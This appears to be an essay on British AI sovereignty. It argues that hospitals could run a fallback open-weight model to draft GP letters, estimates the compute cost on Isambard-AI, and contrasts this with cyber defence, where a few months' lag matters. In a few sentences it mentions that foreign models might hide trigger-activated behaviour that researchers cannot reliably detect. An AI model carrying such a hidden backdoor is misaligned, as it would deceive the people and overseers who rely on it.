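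The author doubts that Britain can safely rely on foreign AI models. American companies increasingly reserve their most powerful models for approved users, and the US government has started to treat access as a favour it can grant. Companies could also stop releasing free models, because these now cost billions to develop and giving them away makes it hard to recover the money. Alibaba did not publish the weights of its latest two Qwen models, and Meta kept back Muse Spark partly for safety reasons. Chinese models might contain hidden behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger, and researchers have no reliable way to find it.

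These are serious risks, though Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November shows that the supply had not yet ended. The harder problem is that the essay proposes using the fallback in fields where small differences in capability matter, such as national security. Being a few months behind does the most damage in those fields, so the essay's own reasoning partly supports Leicht.

The essay's historical example is South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank advised against a Korean steel industry, but by 1981 it called the Korean company POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer. Experts can evidently be wrong about what a country will be good at. But POSCO had Japanese money and technical help, whereas American laboratories try to stop competitors from copying them. AI models also go out of date when competitors release better ones, which doesn't happen with steel.

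### A hospital that loses its model

The argument is easier to settle for a particular service. Suppose that hospitals in England use an American model to draft the letter that each patient's GP receives after a hospital stay. The model reads the patient's notes, and a doctor corrects the draft and signs it. If there are 50,000 letters a day and each draft saves the doctor ten minutes, the model saves more than 8,000 hours a day, or the work of about a thousand doctors.

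If the American model became unavailable, hospitals would stay open, but doctors would have to make up the hours it had saved them. A fallback model a year behind the frontier might need two extra minutes of correction per letter, but it would still save eight of the ten minutes. An American hospital with a better model would not make the British letters any worse, because the two hospitals are not competing for the same patients. Leicht's term "useless" therefore does not apply to a fallback used this way.

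Running a model takes about two operations per parameter in use for each token, a third of what training takes. If the model uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and each letter involves reading 20,000 tokens and writing 1,000:

2 × 37 billion × 21,000 = 1.55 × 10¹⁵ operations per letter

1.55 × 10¹⁵ × 50,000 = 7.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a day

Chips often run well below full speed on this kind of work. At a tenth of full speed, one Isambard-AI chip would perform 8.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a day, so nine could write every letter. The service would need 90 chips, less than 2% of the machine, if it kept ten times as many to cope with busy afternoons and breakdowns. At £1.10 per GPU hour, the 90 chips would cost under £900,000 a year.

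Even if access never stopped, that money would have been a reasonable precaution, like buying an emergency generator for a hospital. In normal times, the hospitals could also use the fallback for one letter in twenty, to keep it working and measure how much worse it was than their usual model.

Most of the effort would go into integrating and checking the model. Engineers would have to connect it to each hospital's records, and doctors would have to check that it did not leave out allergies or invent a diagnosis. Hospitals would also need to be able to change models without rebuilding the service. A good standard, from an opinion article in Fortune (2026), is that a customer can run the same system in a different cloud or on its own premises and keep operating if an outside supplier shuts down.

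The government is funding something similar on a small scale through contracts with Arondite, for swapping models, and Doubleword, for running open-weight ones. According to the Cabinet Office, Doubleword has already tripled the efficiency of running models on Isambard-AI and now aims to halve the cost of each unit of output. Neither contract is for hospitals, but both firms are working on the problems that a hospital fallback would face.

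### Services where a few months matter

Leicht's argument is much stronger for cyber defence. If criminals have the newest model and a bank has one that is six months older, the criminals may find flaws that the bank's model misses. The fallback would still help the bank fix flaws that are easier to find, but it would not keep the bank safe.

He is probably right about many exporters too. A British software company that lost access to Fable while its American competitors kept it would be slower and more expensive, and its customers could leave. A fallback would reduce the harm but not eliminate it.

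In *AI and sovereignty* (2026), the economist Tera Allas suggests deciding these cases one at a time, by asking in which parts of the technology, and for which uses, sovereignty is worth paying for. She points out that there are usually more substitutes than people think, and that other countries could supply the same goods in three-quarters of the trade that now depends on a few suppliers. *Locked in*, from the left-leaning think tank IPPR, describes Britain losing critical systems as a realistic possibility. Both can be right, because a hospital may have a good substitute for its American model while the intelligence services do not.

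### Whether the fallback has to be British

The hospitals in this example don't need a model trained in Britain. They could run Kimi, a Chinese model, on machines with no outside connection, so it could not send patient records to anyone. Kimi might still contain hidden behaviour, but a doctor reads every letter. If ministers ruled out Chinese models, the hospitals could use Amazon's Ergo, which the US government could not switch off once they had downloaded it.

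A new British model would therefore add much to Britain's security only if it were better than Ergo or more trusted. The same is true of its value in negotiations. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that a good domestic alternative would strengthen a country's bargaining position with American companies, but a British model worse than the free ones would put no pressure on them.

Trust is the stronger reason, especially for defence. A model that filters the intelligence reports an analyst sees could do harm that nobody would notice. If British engineers had trained it from scratch, they would at least know what went into it. This favours a fairly small model for a limited set of users, and perhaps Cosine's approach of training on the customer's own code and documents.

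If foreign developers stopped publishing their weights, Britain could still draft hospital letters for years with the models it already had. That would give it time to train a replacement, provided it had kept a team that knew how.
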